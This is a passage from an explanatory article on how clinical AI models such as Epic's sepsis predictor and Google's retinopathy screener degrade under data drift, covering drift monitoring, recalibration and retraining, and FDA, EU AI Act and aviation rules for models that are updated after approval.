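Such cues also easily become unreliable when a hospital changes its routines. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model that has learned to associate orders for a lactate test with sepsis. If the hospital starts to order the test for many more patients, an order is no longer a strong sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. Performance also varies between hospitals. The AUC of Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside evaluations, according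 to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it during real use at four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

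| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who are flagged (%) | 17 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis (%) | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Alerts per case within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
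| Sepsis cases without a usable score (%) | 30.1 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 20.0 |

The new version performed better than the old one, which ran silently on the same patients and reached an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

False alarms have fallen less than the AUC suggests. In Michigan, the new version flagged 17 percent of the patients without sepsis, the same share as the old version did in 2019, and caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases, up from 33 percent. Of the patients it flagged, 13 percent had sepsis, compared with 12 percent before. The share rose so little because sepsis was rarer in the new sample, at 4 percent of visits instead of 7, partly because the two studies defined it differently. If sepsis had still occurred in 7 percent of visits,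 about 21 percent of the flagged patients would have had it.

The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one (last row of the table). These patients made up 30 percent of the cases in Michigan. The model caught 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, or about 42 percent of all cases.

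A hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. In Michigan, the threshold must be as low as 14 for the model to catch 60 percent of cases, so it would catch fewer at Emory's threshold of 37. All four systems had also adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study cannot show how well it works without that step. It also did not measure whether the alerts save lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health organisations still used the old one.

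### Unreadable photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so many countries screen people with diabetes by photographing the back of the eye. In Thailand, nurses first assessed each photograph, then sent it to an eye specialist. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) found that some nurses judged the photographs better than others. Google had developed a model that could grade the photographs immediately.

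An earlier study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), compared such a model with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the Thai screening programme, all clear enough to grade. Beede and colleagues then visited eleven clinics that used the system, where poor lighting spoiled many photographs. The system rejected these, so the clinic had to refer the patient to a specialist.

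Refusing bad input is a fallback that raises the accuracy that developers report. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, and 200 of the photographs are too dark. The model is right on 95 percent of the clear photographs and would be right on 70 percent of the dark ones. If it graded all 1,000, it would make 40 + 60 = 100 errors, an accuracy of 90 percent. If it refuses the dark photographs, it makes 40 errors in 800, an accuracy of 95 percent.

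The 200 people with dark photographs now have to travel to a specialist, perhaps losing a day's pay. If one in ten has the disease, 180 of them don't need the trip. Some people will not go, and if only half do, 10 of the 20 people with the disease remain undiagnosed. If the model could find 70 percent of cases even in dark photographs, it would have missed only 6. Refusal finds more cases than a poor answer only if the share of patients who reach the specialist is higher than the share of cases the poor answer would have found. Better lighting, a second photograph or a specialist who reads the dark one remotely would avoid the choice between refusal and a poor answer.

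A later study in the national programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 percent accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, and retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Screening led to referrals for 31.5 percent of patients, whether for eye disease, poor vision or ungradable photographs. Because that figure combines all three reasons, it cannot be used to work out how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph.

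### When COVID-19 arrived

In spring 2020, hospitals filled with patients whose disease was absent from every existing model's training data. Hospitals also cancelled planned operations, which kept many healthier patients away. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the first Epic model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

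| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert (%) | 9 | 21 |

The loss of healthier patients cannot explain the whole increase. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14 percent, not 21. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before, or whose data resembled those of patients with sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so these figures don't show how many of the alerts were wrong. They point out that even correct alerts might have had limited use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many.

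*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes that a model trained before vaccination to predict deaths from COVID-19 would greatly overestimate the risk afterwards. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of a German university hospital, observes that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how far the data would change, so adjustments were possible only in retrospect.

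### How drift monitoring works

Nurses noticed the extra sepsis alerts because each one interrupted their work. A model that reads X-rays in the background can go wrong with fewer complaints. Drift monitoring looks for changes in the incoming data themselves, without waiting for correct answers. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested it on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken between 2016 and 2020. Their best method works as follows:

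1. The program draws a reference sample of older X-rays and a sample of recent ones. For the COVID-19 test, each had 500 images from a period of at least 30 days, with a gap of 30 days between the periods.
2. It compresses each image into 512 numbers with one network and adds the 14 outputs of the classifier that the hospital wants to monitor, one for each type of finding.
3. It measures how different the two samples are.
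4. It mixes the two samples, splits them at random many times and measures the difference each time.
5. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a difference as large as the real one.

The measure in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy. If k(x, x′) is the similarity of two images, its square is

MMD² = average k within the old sample + average k within the new sample − 2 × average k between the samples.

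Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among the old images, 0.62 among the new ones and 0.55 between old and new. The result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.12, chance is unlikely to explain the result, and the program raises an alarm.

During the first wave of COVID-19, the classifier's average AUC hardly changed, while the monitor detected the shift after a delay. Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that performance is a poor guide to whether the data have changed, but a change in the data is also a poor guide to whether performance has changed. The classifier's task was to recognise 14 general findings, such as pneumonia and cloudy areas in the lung, and it may still have done this just as well in patients with COVID-19. Detecting a change in the patients therefore did not show that the classifier had become worse. *Detectable, Task-Relevant,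 or Harmful?* examines this distinction and asks what has changed, and what action is justified, when different monitors disagree.

Monitoring the data is still useful. An average score over 14 findings can hide a fall in one of them, and Kore and colleagues found that scores for single findings were more sensitive but noisier. A change in the mix of patients can also make the performance check inaccurate. Suppose a model is right for 92 percent of men and 80 percent of women, and each month an expert checks its results for 90 men and 10 women because those were once the proportions in the hospital. The check gives an accuracy of about 91 percent. If the proportions reverse, the true accuracy falls to about 81 percent, but the check still gives 91.

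The method needs a lot of data. Kore and colleagues tested it by adding men to the recent sample. With 4,000 images in each sample, the monitor raised an alarm once the added men made up 40 percent of the recent one. With 500 images in each, it never raised an alarm. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also varied between groups for no obvious reason. Added patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm when they made up 5 percent of the recent sample, but added patients over 65 had to make up 30 percent.

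False alarms are the other difficulty. If each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a hospital that tested every day would get about 18 a year even if nothing changed. If each test used the last 14 days of data, the false alarms would tend to cluster, because consecutive tests would share most of their data.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar monitor, with 14-day windows, to the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The paper's model uses 91 facts about a patient, mostly laboratory results, to predict whether the patient will die within two weeks. The monitor found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test, but it did find shifts when the number of times two other blood tests were done changed at another hospital. After these shifts, the model's AUC fell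 by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. The monitor also found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, but none over the pandemic period as a whole.

### Late labels and treated patients

A hospital has to wait to measure a model's accuracy directly. For the Toronto model, checking a prediction that a patient would survive takes two weeks. A prediction that a patient will develop cancer within five years may take five years to check. In radiology, an expert has to supply the correct answer, and experts' time is expensive. Kore and colleagues used a program that quickly extracts labels from radiologists' written reports, but a new disease can change the reports as well as the images.

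Even when the labels arrive, treatment has altered them. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30 percent risk of death, which triggers an alert. Doctors respond with treatment that halves the risk, so 15 patients die instead of 30. In the records, the model now appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If developers retrain it on these records without accounting for the treatment, it will predict a 15 percent risk for such patients. This error grows with the number of deaths that the response to the alerts prevents. If 15 percent is too low to trigger an alert, the next 100 such patients get no extra treatment, and 30 of them die.

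An alert can also make a model look better than it is. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics. A false alarm that prompts a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics can therefore be counted as correct. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, and the hospitals had already been getting alerts from the old one, so the effect was probably small in this study. A hospital introducing its first sepsis model has less reason to assume the effect is small.

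### From a new threshold to full retraining

If a model has become worse, the hospital has four main repairs, each of which changes more than the one before:

- A new threshold changes which patients trigger an alert and leaves every score as it is.
- Recalibration converts the scores into correct probabilities with one or two new numbers.
- Partial retraining adjusts some of the weights, often only those in a network's last layer.
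- Full retraining estimates all the weights again.

Suppose a disease used to affect 5 percent of patients and now affects 10 percent, but still causes the same symptoms and test results. By Bayes' rule, the odds of having it then rise by the same factor for every patient:

(0.10/0.90) / (0.05/0.95) = 2.11.

A patient with an old risk of 20 percent has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 2.11 gives 0.53, which is a risk of 35 percent.

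| Risk according to the old model (%) | Risk after recalibration (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 35 |
| 50 | 68 |
| 80 | 89 |

The percentages cannot all double, because 80 percent would become 160. If doctors want to act at a true risk of 10 percent, the hospital could instead keep the old scores and lower the alert threshold from 10 to 5 percent. The same patients would trigger alerts as with corrected scores, but anyone who read a score would still see a risk that is too low.

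A second number allows for a model that has become too confident or too cautious:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

In the example, a is ln 2.11, or 0.75, and b is 1. If the model now gives too many extreme scores, b is below 1 and pulls them towards the middle.

The correction requires knowing why the disease has become more common. If the hospital now admits older patients and the model already takes age into account, its average score will have risen to 10 percent without the correction. Multiplying the odds by 2.11 would then give a patient with a true risk of 10 percent a score of 19 percent. Developers can check whether the scores have already adjusted by comparing the average score with the share of recent patients who had the disease. With 200 labelled patients, 20 of them ill, the standard error of that share is about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish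 10 percent from 5 percent.

Recalibration cannot improve the AUC, because it leaves the patients in the same order (as long as b is positive). If patients with COVID-19 and patients with bacterial sepsis get the same scores before recalibration, they still will afterwards. Separating them requires new weights, which take more data to fit.

### Retraining on too few patients

A linear model shows how much more. Estimating d weights from n patients by least squares adds an average error on new patients of

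d/(n − d − 1),

if the inputs are normally distributed and the noise in the outcome has variance 1. Take a model with 91 weights, as many as the Toronto model has inputs. Suppose that a shift has added 0.30 to its error. Suppose also that, with unlimited data, recalibration would leave 0.15 of this, retraining 10 of the weights would leave 0.05, and full retraining would leave nothing. The table adds the error from the limited sample.

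| Local patients | No repair | Recalibration (2 numbers) | Partial retraining (10 weights) | Full retraining (91 weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.31 | No unique solution |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The best repair depends on the sample size. Recalibration is best with 50 patients, partial retraining with 200 or 1,000, and full retraining with 10,000. With 200 patients, full retraining is almost three times as bad as leaving the model alone, although it would look better on the training data. The retrained model overfits, so its average squared error would be about 0.55 on the 200 patients it learned from, well below the noise of 1, and 1.84 on new patients. Only testing on held-out patients can detect this.

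For a rare disease, the effective sample is smaller than the number of patients. A thousand patients with a sepsis rate of 2 percent include only 20 cases, and a model can't learn much about sepsis from the other 980. Penalizing changes to the model's existing weights helps, because the model then changes only where the local data give strong evidence.

### Comparing the repairs on real patients

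*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of retraining on intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. Of the four tasks, sepsis prediction worsened most over time. The AUC of a network trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 fell by 0.09 on patients from 2017 to 2019. The table restates the results for 100 typical patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alert set at a predicted risk of 10 percent.

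| Training patients | Test patients | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2008–2016, plus 1,500 recent patients without labels | 2017–2019 | 28 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

Retraining on newer records helped, but adding unlabelled records from recent patients made almost no difference. The method in the fourth row trains the network so that a second network cannot distinguish old patients from recent ones, much as Neural-Fly's training removes information about wind speed. In a hospital this can remove real differences, for instance if sepsis has become more or less common. Other methods of this type did no better.

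Training on recent patients generally gave better predictions than training on a larger number of earlier ones. For sepsis, the network in the last row was trained on about 5,000 patients, and the one trained on data from 2008 to 2016 on about 12,100. Across the tasks, training on recent patients gave an AUC up to 0.07 higher, although it did not always improve predictions of death and the need for a ventilator. But Guo and colleagues trained and tested the network in the last row on patients from the same years, which a hospital could do only after those years were over.

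Training on several hospitals provides more data without waiting. When Subasri and colleagues trained their model on all seven Toronto hospitals, its AUC rose by an average of 0.04 in both teaching and community hospitals. The gain is uncertain for the community hospitals, because there were only two and the standard deviation was also 0.04. Models from teaching hospitals worked in community hospitals, but not the other way round. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* also credits varied hospital populations with better results at new sites, based on earlier work by the same team on delirium, sepsis and kidney injury. However, Epic's first model came from three health systems and still did badly in Michigan, because more patients cannot correct a poor definition of the outcome.

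Subasri and colleagues also used their drift monitor to trigger model updates, and report that this significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic. They simulated this on past records, in which no doctor had acted on the model's predictions. In a working hospital, the data for the next update would include patients whom an alert had saved.

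## Rules for models that change after approval

A regulator approves a model based on tests of that specific model. Retraining replaces the model's weights, and test-time adaptation can change them with every batch of images, so the test results no longer describe the model in use.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, including diagnostic software. A manufacturer that wants to change an authorised device generally has to apply again (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and manufacturers generally lock the models in them so that they don't change with use (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *AEGIS*, 2026).

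A locked model does not adapt when patients and scanners change. FDA therefore proposed a compromise in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The manufacturer describes in its application the changes it plans to make and the tests they must pass. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

### The three parts of a change plan

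FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain, and FDA's current edition (2025) keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether software or a person makes the change, how often, and whether all hospitals get the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
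- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law, and FDA can have the product seized.

Much of the protocol is meant to prevent overfitting. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from several hospitals that supplied no training data. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will avoid bias if it uses the same test data repeatedly. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If a manufacturer tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

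Each new version should be compared with the original device as well as the previous version. Otherwise, small losses could add up. If each update is allowed to be 1.5 percentage points worse than the one before, ten updates could lower sensitivity, the share of cases the model detects, from 90 to 75 percent.

### An invented plan for a new X-ray machine

The following plan is illustrative and its numbers are invented, but the task comes from one of FDA's hypothetical examples. The software finds chest X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube and moves them up the radiologist's queue. It detects 90 percent of misplaced tubes in images from the X-ray machine for which FDA authorised it. Hospitals then start buying another machine, whose images have different noise and contrast.

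1. The manufacturer plans to retrain the network for X-ray machines that meet a stated minimum resolution. All hospitals will get the same version, at most twice a year, after an engineer has approved its release.
2. It collects pictures from six hospitals, trains on four and keeps the other two for testing. The test set has 400 misplaced tubes from each type of machine.
3. A new version passes if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity is above 85 percent on both machines. (A real plan would also limit false alarms and test groups of patients separately.)
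4. After release, the manufacturer informs the hospitals, monitors the results and restores the previous version if sensitivity falls too far.
5. The impact assessment names the main risk, which is that learning the new machine's pictures could make the network worse on the old ones.

For a measured sensitivity s on n cases, the lower end of the interval is about

s − 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/n).

| Version | Sensitivity, old machine (%) | Lower end | Sensitivity, new machine (%) | Lower end | Result |
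|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 73.9 | Fails on the new machine |
| Retrained on new pictures only | 86.0 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 88.2 | Fails on the old machine |
| Retrained on old and new pictures | 89.5 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 87.6 | Passes |

The FDA wants every plan to state that the manufacturer will record such a failure and will not release the change. The manufacturer can release the version in the last row only if its protocol already described training on both kinds of pictures. If the manufacturer came up with that method after the first failure, it would probably need a new application.

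The test also needs enough cases. With 100 misplaced tubes instead of 400, the confidence interval for a sensitivity of 90 percent would extend down to 84.1 percent, so a version as good as the original would usually fail. If 5 percent of X-rays show a misplaced tube, collecting 400 cases takes about 8,000 X-rays from each machine.

### Changes that need a new application

FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, each of which has an authorised plan.

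| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software | Works with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | Works with a heat-sensing camera, or gives advice directly to patients |
| Feeding-tube software | Catches more misplaced tubes and works with more X-ray machines | Also looks for collapsed lungs |
| Patient monitor | Gives fewer false alarms and catches nearly as many emergencies or more | Predicts emergencies before they begin |
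| Ventilator software | Retrains for one group of patients at particular hospitals | Does the same retraining, but determines the correct answers by another method |

The amount of retraining matters less than whether the plan covers both the change and the method. In the FDA's example, the collapsed-lung function is trained on the same images as the feeding-tube function and is just as accurate, but the plan did not mention this new use.

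*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring, was updated under a plan. The retrained version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient could appear in both the training and test data.

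Such plans are still rare. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 (5.4 percent) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). They call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has identified yet. Timing may explain part of the low uptake, since FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024.

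### The European AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and providers can use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A sepsis model has this problem when its alerts prompt treatment that changes the records it will next learn from.

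Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not list which kinds of data corruption to test. European standards bodies are supposed to supply these details in harmonised standards. A system that meets those standards is presumed to comply. The bodies missed their 2025 deadline and then adopted a faster procedure, aiming to finish by the end of 2026.

The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment or education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The later date applies to most diagnostic software. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission must decide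 by August 2, 2027 where medical-device law already protects people well enough to replace duties under the AI Act.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this documentation must be.

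Experts disagree on whether the EU has an equivalent of the American plan. Freyer and colleagues write that the AI Act already allows change plans, while Afdideh and colleagues write that no EU law yet provides an equivalent route. They may mostly be using different definitions, because Article 43(4) of the Act grants an exemption without describing how to review a plan. A diagnostic model must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which the same update may still trigger a new assessment. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change plans to that regulation, and the proposal was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

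### Choosing the thresholds

American and European rules both leave manufacturers to decide how large a drop in accuracy should stop an update. Afdideh and colleagues built software, AEGIS, that applies fixed thresholds to every retrained model, and demonstrated it on a sepsis model with a test set of 4,067 patients. AEGIS rejects a new version if its sensitivity is below 0.65. It flags the version for clinicians to review if sensitivity is below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the original model's 0.723. A drift score from 0 to 1 measures how far the incoming data have changed, and a moderate score leads to conditional approval. A separate alarm applies to the version already in use. The table shows four rounds in which the researchers deliberately changed or corrupted the data.

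| Round | Sensitivity of the new version | AUC | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.809 | 0.922 | 0.41 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 0.702 | 0.922 | 0.00 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 0.697 | 0.920 | 1.00 | Approval, with an alarm about the version in use |
| 10 | 0.428 | 0.912 | 1.00 | Rejection, with an alarm about the version in use |

In round 10 the new version missed 57 percent of sepsis cases, although its AUC had hardly fallen. It still ranked patients well but gave too few of them a score above the threshold, so a manufacturer that tested only the AUC would have approved it. The separate alarm is useful because rejecting an update leaves the old version running, and in round 10 the old version was failing too. A hospital then needs a fallback, such as switching the alerts off.

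The decisions in rounds 7 and 8 are hard to reconcile. The round 8 version was further below the original sensitivity than the round 7 version, yet AEGIS approved it without review. Afdideh and colleagues describe all the thresholds as illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

In a test on real data from two hospitals, the drift score detected every change of hospital and gave no false alarms when each batch had at least 500 patients. An intensive-care unit that admits 20 patients a day would need 25 days to collect that many. The score measures only changes in the inputs, so it would miss a change in how those inputs relate to sepsis.

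The FDA's database of adverse events is unlikely to fill that gap, because gradual drift does not count as an adverse event and so nobody has to report it.

### Cars and aircraft

Traditional safety standards for cars deal with faults, such as a broken wire. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken but a sensor or program is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing low sun. The Tesla inquiry concerns such hazards. Under the standard, developers have to look for conditions that trigger them, test the car in those conditions, restrict its use where necessary and watch for further hazards once people are driving it. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their training data and monitoring after sale, but neither document is law in itself.

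The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. The Omnibus extended this arrangement to machinery, which includes many robots. The Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules so that they apply by August 2, 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken the strictest position on models that learn in operation. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning excludes them and covers only models frozen at approval. Applicants must define the conditions in which a model may operate, test its stability under small changes and its robustness in adverse conditions, and monitor whether it stays within its limits. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first formal proposals for AI.

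| Rules | Noise tests | Limits on input conditions | Monitoring in use | Time limit for recovering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Difficult cases, but no fixed list of corruptions | Yes, such as a minimum camera quality | Expected | None |
| EU AI Act | General duty of resilience, with details left to standards | Instructions must describe suitable inputs where appropriate | Required | None |
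| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Tests in conditions that trigger hazards | Yes | Yes | None |
| EASA concept paper | Stability and robustness tests | Yes | Yes | None |

The nearest equivalent to a recovery time is in ISO 26262, the car standard for faults. When a fault occurs, the car has to reach a safe state before the fault could cause a dangerous event. This limits how long a fallback may take but does not require the model to become accurate again.

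### Frozen models or permitted changes

The main argument for frozen models is that people use exactly what the regulator tested. But a frozen model's accuracy still depends on the patients and the equipment. In the X-ray example, the original network, with the same weights, caught 90 percent of misplaced tubes on one machine and 78 percent on the other.

Frozen models also make accidents easier to investigate, because investigators can run the same model on the same input again. An adaptive system could allow this too if it stored its weights after each update. In a ResNet-50, Tent changes about 53,000 numbers, which take up 0.2 megabytes. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second, processed in batches of 64, would lead to about 40,000 updates a day, which would take less than 9 gigabytes to store. Even with stored weights, though, a doctor could get different answers for the same X-ray on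 Monday and Friday.

Supporters of permitted changes argue that a static model gradually loses accuracy as patients, treatments and measurements change. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that patients need. Regulators can answer that quick updates may be bad ones. Suppose a model loses half a point of accuracy a month, and each update restores it. The average loss is 3 points if the model is updated every 12 months and 0.75 if it is updated every 3 months. If some of the quick updates go wrong and lower accuracy by 20 points until the next update, while the slow ones never do, the quick schedule is better only when fewer than about one in nine of its updates go wrong. The case for faster changes therefore depends on how well tests catch bad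 updates.

Freyer and colleagues object that change plans cover only what a manufacturer can anticipate, which is often too little for innovative devices. No plan written in 2019 would have named COVID-19, for example. A plan could instead describe a general procedure, such as retraining on the last 90 days of data whatever the cause of the shift. But FDA asks for specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and early in an epidemic few patients have a confirmed diagnosis to test against.

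### Updating weights during use

FDA guidance does not rule out continuous learning. It covers updates that software makes automatically, but recognises that they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not permit unrestricted autonomous learning.

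A method like Tent would have trouble with the protocol. Testing every update on 800 labelled pictures before using it would take over 12 times as much computing as classifying a batch of 64. The larger difficulty is that the test pictures come from the old conditions. A network that has adapted well to a new scanner may do worse on pictures from the old one and fail the test, and labelled pictures from the new scanner may not exist yet.

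A regulator could instead approve the updating procedure after testing it on many simulated streams. Scheduled resets would make this much easier. If the program restores the original network every 1,000 batches of 64 pictures and clears everything else it has stored, its state never depends on more than the last 64,000 pictures. The manufacturer would then need to test only streams of that length, however long the device stays in use. It would need about 3,000 streams with no collapses to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one stream in 1,000 ends in collapse, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Those streams would contain 192 million pictures, fewer than Press and colleagues corrupted to calibrate their long-term test. The result would hold only for conditions like the simulated ones.

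This might fit an FDA plan that uses the reset interval and the simulated conditions as limits. Article 43(4) could also cover it if "determined in advance" can mean a range of possible weights, which the Act leaves open. Freyer and colleagues doubt that change plans can accommodate open-ended learning, and a system without resets or other firm limits would have a much weaker case. Continuous weight updates do not qualify under EASA's concept paper.

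Some of the adaptive robots would be easier to approve. The A1's network weights stay fixed while it walks, so a regulator could test the policy and estimator as a single fixed program, over the range of loads and surfaces the manufacturer wants approval for.
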